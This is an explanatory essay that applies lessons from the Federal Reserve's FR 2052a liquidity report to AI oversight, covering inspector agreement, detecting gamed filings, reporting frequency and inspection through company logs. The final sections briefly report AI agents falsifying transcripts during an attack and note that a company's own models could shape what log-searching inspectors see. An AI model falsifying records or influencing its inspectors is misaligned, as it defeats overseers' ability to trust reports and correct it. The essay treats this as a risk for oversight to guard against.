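In spring 2008, after the Federal Reserve agreed to finance JP Morgan's takeover of the investment bank Bear Stearns, Fed staff moved into several Wall Street firms, according to Risk.net's *Fed heightens its scrutiny of investment banks*. The New York Fed later said that these monitors represented a potential lender, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) remained the supervisor. Part of the monitors' job was to make sure the firms kept improving their liquidity. Stress tests run by the Fed and the SEC in May and June showed that Lehman Brothers lacked the liquidity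 or capital to survive a shock like the one that hit Bear Stearns, according to *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*, a case study of the Fed's lending to Lehman. Correctly identifying these weaknesses did not prevent Lehman's failure that September.

In 2010, supervisory letter SR 10-06 told banks to monitor liquidity in each legal entity as well as in the whole group, and warned that examiners might ask for daily figures. In September 2013, the Federal Reserve proposed a standard report, FR 2052a. The Fed's *OMB Supporting Statement for the Liquidity Monitoring Reports* (2013) attributes the proposal to the financial crisis, when supervisors needed timely data and figures for a whole group were not enough. A group might hold $10 billion in cash while the subsidiary that owes money tomorrow can't get at it. An AI developer's average figures could mislead officials in the same way if most teams review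 their agents' work carefully and one team doesn't review it at all.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Spring 2008 | Fed staff begin monitoring investment banks on site |
| 2010 | SR 10-06 tells banks that examiners may request daily liquidity figures |
| 19 September 2013 | The Fed proposes FR 2052a |
| 15 August 2014 | The Fed publishes its final decision |
| 15 September 2014 | The first reports are due, with figures for 11 September |
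| 2 December 2014 | The Fed proposes a major revision |
| 14 December 2015 | The largest firms start daily reporting on the revised form |

It isn't clear how many of the form's questions go back to 2008. But the Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2014), the notice announcing the final decision, says the form replaced supervisors' existing data requests with an "expanded and more standardized" collection. The Fed believed it already received much of the data from most of the banks about as often as the form would require. The form therefore came after years of data requests, when supervisors knew roughly what they wanted and most banks could supply it.

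The form still required some judgment. Banks had to agree with their supervisors on which subsidiaries needed separate figures, and the choice didn't depend on size alone. The form also covered only some banks at first. Eight US banks had to report every business day, and eight foreign banks with large US brokerage businesses filed a shorter version twice a month. Other foreign banks continued to answer liquidity questions in examinations until 2017, when the revised form began to cover many of them.

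### What the move cost

Banks complained that the form came while regulators were still writing the liquidity coverage ratio, a rule that requires large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets for 30 days of stress. One commenter asked the Fed to drop the first version and wait for the final rule. The Fed went ahead, then proposed the revision less than three months after the first filings. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Complex Institution Liquidity Monitoring Report (FR 2052a)* (2015), the new version let officials check compliance with the finished rule. It divided the data into ten tables and replaced spreadsheets with a format better suited to detailed data. Banks that had just built systems for the first version had to change them.

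As concessions, the Fed set later starting dates and excused some foreign banks from filing. It also dropped a plan to make banks certify some of their reports, because the systems were new and it expected to change the form soon. Deliberately false entries were still illegal.

A form saves officials' time partly by giving the work to companies, so it isn't necessarily cheap overall. The Federal Reserve's *OMB Supporting Statement for the Liquidity Monitoring Reports* (2014) gives a final estimate of 200 hours of work for each daily FR 2052a report, up from 150 in the proposal. At 251 reports a year, that is 50,200 hours per bank, or about 25 full-time employees. The Fed expected this form and a simpler one for smaller banks to cost the industry about $23 million a year and the Fed itself about $2 million.

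The Fed also planned to test new questions. It could ask up to 16 institutions for about 65 extra items in ten rounds, with 30 days' notice before the first. Two rounds would help it refine the questions and check whether the data were complete, three weekly rounds would test consistency, and five daily rounds would simulate live reporting. Useful items could then go on the form. An AI overseer could run a smaller version of this trial. It would probably need the trial more than the Fed did, because banks already measured most of these items in dollars, while developers have no common unit for most indicators.

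The Federal Reserve's *FR 2052a Complex Institution Liquidity Monitoring Report* page lists eight earlier versions of the form, dated from September 2014 to March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2025) has since extended the form for three years without revision, so the definitions seem to have settled.

Examiners kept looking at liquidity after the form came into use. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2018) described an annual review that covered all the largest firms. Around 2019, examiners replaced that review with other types of examination, according to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Liquidity Program Operating Manual* (2020).

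### A test for moving to a form

An overseer needs a way to tell when inspectors' judgments have become consistent enough to move an indicator to a form. The tests in this section are illustrations, and their cut-offs would need trial and adjustment.

One test is to have two inspectors assess the same records separately and see whether they reach the same value. For example, each could judge whether the human review in 20 projects was adequate.

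| | Inspector B: adequate | Inspector B: inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector A: adequate | 10 | 1 |
| Inspector A: inadequate | 1 | 8 |

They agree on 18 of the 20 projects, or 90%. But they would agree on some projects even if they guessed, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each inspector calls 11 of the 20 projects (55%) adequate and nine (45%) inadequate. If they assigned these labels at random, they would both say "adequate" 0.55 × 0.55 of the time and both say "inadequate" 0.45 × 0.45 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.505, and kappa is:

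κ = (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.80

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly every case looks fine. Suppose two inspectors review 20 projects. They both call 18 adequate, and each calls a different one of the other two inadequate. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is about −0.05 because they never identified the same bad project.

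An overseer might require two inspectors' ratings to reach a kappa of at least 0.8 before moving an indicator to a form. With only 20 projects, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1, so 100 projects would be safer. The projects should come from several companies and include some known failures. A high kappa shows only that the inspectors agree. If a company's records omit a problem, both inspectors can miss it and still agree.

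### Tests for moving back

Reported values that cluster just on the safe side of a threshold are a reason to re-examine the indicator. Suppose officials inspect any developer whose experts review less than 90% of changes to its training code. In the first year, the five developers report 71%, 84%, 88%, 94% and 97%. Two years later, they report 91%, 91%, 92%, 92% and 93%. The three lowest developers may have improved, as officials wanted, or they may have started counting quicker reviews. The two highest have apparently fallen towards the threshold, since no developer now reports more than 93%.

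Inspectors can find out more by recalculating a random sample of reported values. Suppose they check 20 and find six that are wrong by more than an agreed margin, all in the company's favour. If honest mistakes were equally likely in either direction, the chance that all six would favour the company is 1 in 64. Gaming is then more likely than carelessness, although a badly worded question could also bias every answer in the same direction.

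| What officials see | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Values cluster at the safe end, and inspectors confirm them | Companies have improved, or the measure has saturated | Keep it as a minimum standard and look for a harder measure |
| Values cluster at the safe end, and inspectors keep finding worse ones | Gaming | Return the indicator to inspectors |
| Inspectors find errors in both directions | Unclear definition | Rewrite the question and test it again |
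| Values are accurate, but incidents increase anyway | Decayed proxy | Have inspectors look for what the measure misses |

When an indicator returns to inspectors, companies can keep reporting it on the form so that the record stays unbroken, while officials stop using it to decide which companies don't need inspection. But the form will get very long if officials never delete anything. ARI's blueprint would let regulators add areas of risk that developers must address, but never summarily remove one. That is a reasonable protection for broad areas such as biological weapons. It would be a poor rule for individual questions, because each obsolete question takes companies time to answer and gives officials another figure to misread.

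### How much can change between filings

The faster an indicator changes, the more often companies have to report it. If a capability measure doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) over m months.

| Time between filings | Growth between filings |
|---|---|
| One month | 1.2-fold |
| Three months | 1.7-fold |
| Six months | 2.8-fold |
| One year | 8-fold |

METR estimates that its time horizon measure doubled about every 131 days, which is close to this rate. When the measure doubles, an old filing becomes a poor guide to the newest model, even if the danger doesn't double.

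This growth also affects where officials should set a trigger for inspection. To visit before a model's time horizon reaches 16 hours, they would have to act at about 9.5 hours if companies file quarterly, or at only two hours if they file annually. The two-hour trigger would send inspectors to many companies whose models were still far from 16 hours. Filing delays make this worse. If quarterly figures arrive six weeks late, they are four and a half months old when the next set arrives, and the time horizon has more than doubled.

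Bank supervisors also found that quarterly averages could hide rapid changes in banks' positions, so the Federal Reserve (2021) used FR 2052a data to construct daily liquidity ratios. The largest banks now file the form every business day. Others file monthly, but the Fed can temporarily ask them to report more often during periods of stress. An AI overseer could likewise ask for more frequent reports when a developer begins an unusually large training run, but daily reports on who may enter a server room would mostly waste time.

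Officials also need to be able to change the questions quickly. Almost a year passed between the Fed's proposal of FR 2052a and the first reports, long enough for the measure in the table to grow nearly eightfold. To fill the gap, the overseer could send all five developers the same temporary question, with 30 days to answer. The question would expire after two quarters unless it proved useful enough for the permanent form.

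### How filings and inspections can feed each other

An inspector can use unusual filings to decide where to start, such as a sharp change from the company's past filings or two answers that seem to conflict. For example, a developer might report that agents now make four times as many changes to its code, while the number of reviewers and the time they spend on each change have stayed the same. If those figures are right, people must now review a much smaller share of the changes, so the inspector could ask which ones go unreviewed.

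Information from outside the regular filings can also start an inspection. Under ARI's blueprint, an incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure could prompt an examination for cause. Regulators would then use the combined findings of examinations to help write the next safety standards. An overseer could likewise use inspection findings to revise its form.

The biology filters that Anthropic had left off for some contractors show how an inspection finding could become a new field on the form. An inspector who found such a gap at one company could ask the others whether they had checked every route by which people reach their models. If several hadn't, the new field could require each company to list its routes and report the share of conversations on each one that a filter had screened. Companies would then have to look at each route separately.

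This exchange could also make inspectors too dependent on the form. If they visit only after an odd filing, a company that files plausible but wrong figures may never receive a visit, and nobody will learn that the figures are wrong. An overseer with 40 inspection days might use 20 to follow up on filings and incidents, 15 to look into whatever its inspectors find suspicious, and five to visit projects drawn at random. This split is only an example, but the overseer should keep the random visits even when the other work seems more urgent.

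### Inspection through the company's own logs

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes connecting the two channels more closely. The United States and China would let each other's inspectors into their frontier developers to verify an agreed slowdown. Inspectors would have physical access, could question employees, and could read but not alter company messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search this material. A government could use the same method at home without an agreement with China.

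The proposal would turn some of what inspectors now have to request into routine data.

| What inspectors could read from logs every day | What they would still have to judge |
|---|---|
| Which jobs use the most compute | Whether a job is research into new capabilities |
| How long agents work without a person stepping in | Whether that is too long for the task |
| How much compute goes to running models internally | Whether the models are building their successors |
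| How much a model's scores rise after further training | Whether the rise comes from better safety or greater ability |

Direct access to logs would also make it easier to move an indicator between inspection and a form. When an overseer changes a definition on an ordinary form, the new figures are no longer comparable with the old ones. With the logs, officials could apply the new definition to last year's records and see the whole trend. They could also test a question on past data before asking any company to report it.

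The commentary argues that developers already keep extensive logs, so access might require little more than read-only permissions, but it doesn't discuss whether those logs are complete. OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of some transcripts during the Hugging Face attack, and the setting that turned off Anthropic's filters also stopped alerts from being recorded. Employees who know that officials can read their messages may also have important conversations elsewhere. To find hidden projects, the commentary suggests comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the compute that developers declare, and checking satellite images and electricity use. Those checks could reveal an undeclared data centre, but they wouldn't recover conversations that employees kept out of the logs.

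Inspectors would also come to depend on the AI that searches the logs. If they use the company's own agents, the models under inspection could influence what the inspectors see. An outside model avoids that problem but needs access to the company's secrets. Inspectors could test either one by planting 50 known violations in a copy of the logs and counting how many the model finds. Finding 45 would be encouraging, but inspectors would still know little about how well the model detects kinds of violations nobody thought to plant.

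False alarms would limit how much inspectors gain from the search. Suppose a company runs 200,000 jobs a week and the AI wrongly flags 0.5% of them. Inspectors would get 1,000 false alarms a week. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take more than 330 hours, or about eight people working full time. Inspectors would have to limit the search to the largest or most unusual jobs, so they would again have to decide where to look.

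An account that can read everything would also attract thieves. The commentary responds that determined states can already steal much of what developers know. That argument may be fair for two governments that would otherwise spy on each other, but it is less persuasive for a domestic regulator, whose access could add to the risk of theft by criminals and rival companies.

### Moving too early or too late

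If an overseer moves an indicator to a form too early, it may lock in a poor definition. Companies then build reporting systems that they soon have to replace, and officials may compare figures that mean different things. If it moves the indicator too late, inspectors, who are hard to replace, waste time asking questions that a clerk could answer, and companies receive slightly different requests from each team. ARI expects that government can maintain the necessary expertise but probably can't carry out enough examinations as developers, models and areas of risk multiply.

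The worst mistake is to stop inspecting as soon as the form begins. An overseer can avoid it by deciding separately when to start the form and when to end inspection. It could add a question to the form fairly early and keep inspecting the same subject for about a year, comparing the two sets of answers. The overlap takes more work, but it shows whether the form misses anything while inspectors still know enough to notice. Some checks should continue after that. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission saved inspection time by folding its separate check of plants' reported indicators into other inspections, but this works only if inspectors still make time for the check.

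Companies also need advance notice of changes. When the Fed revised FR 2052a, it invited the largest firms to submit data voluntarily two weeks before the new daily reports began. Most other firms had more than a year to prepare, and at first had 15 days to submit each report. An AI overseer could announce permanent changes on one date each year and use temporary questions for anything urgent. Companies would then know when their systems might have to change, and officials could still react within weeks.

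A rule against frequent reversals would also help. Once a bank grows large enough to file a liquidity report, it generally has to keep filing until its assets have stayed below the threshold for four consecutive quarters. An overseer could require several bad quarters before removing a question from the form, so that one odd result didn't force companies to dismantle a system they might soon need again. Inspectors could still investigate suspected gaming immediately, because they can examine an indicator while companies are reporting it.
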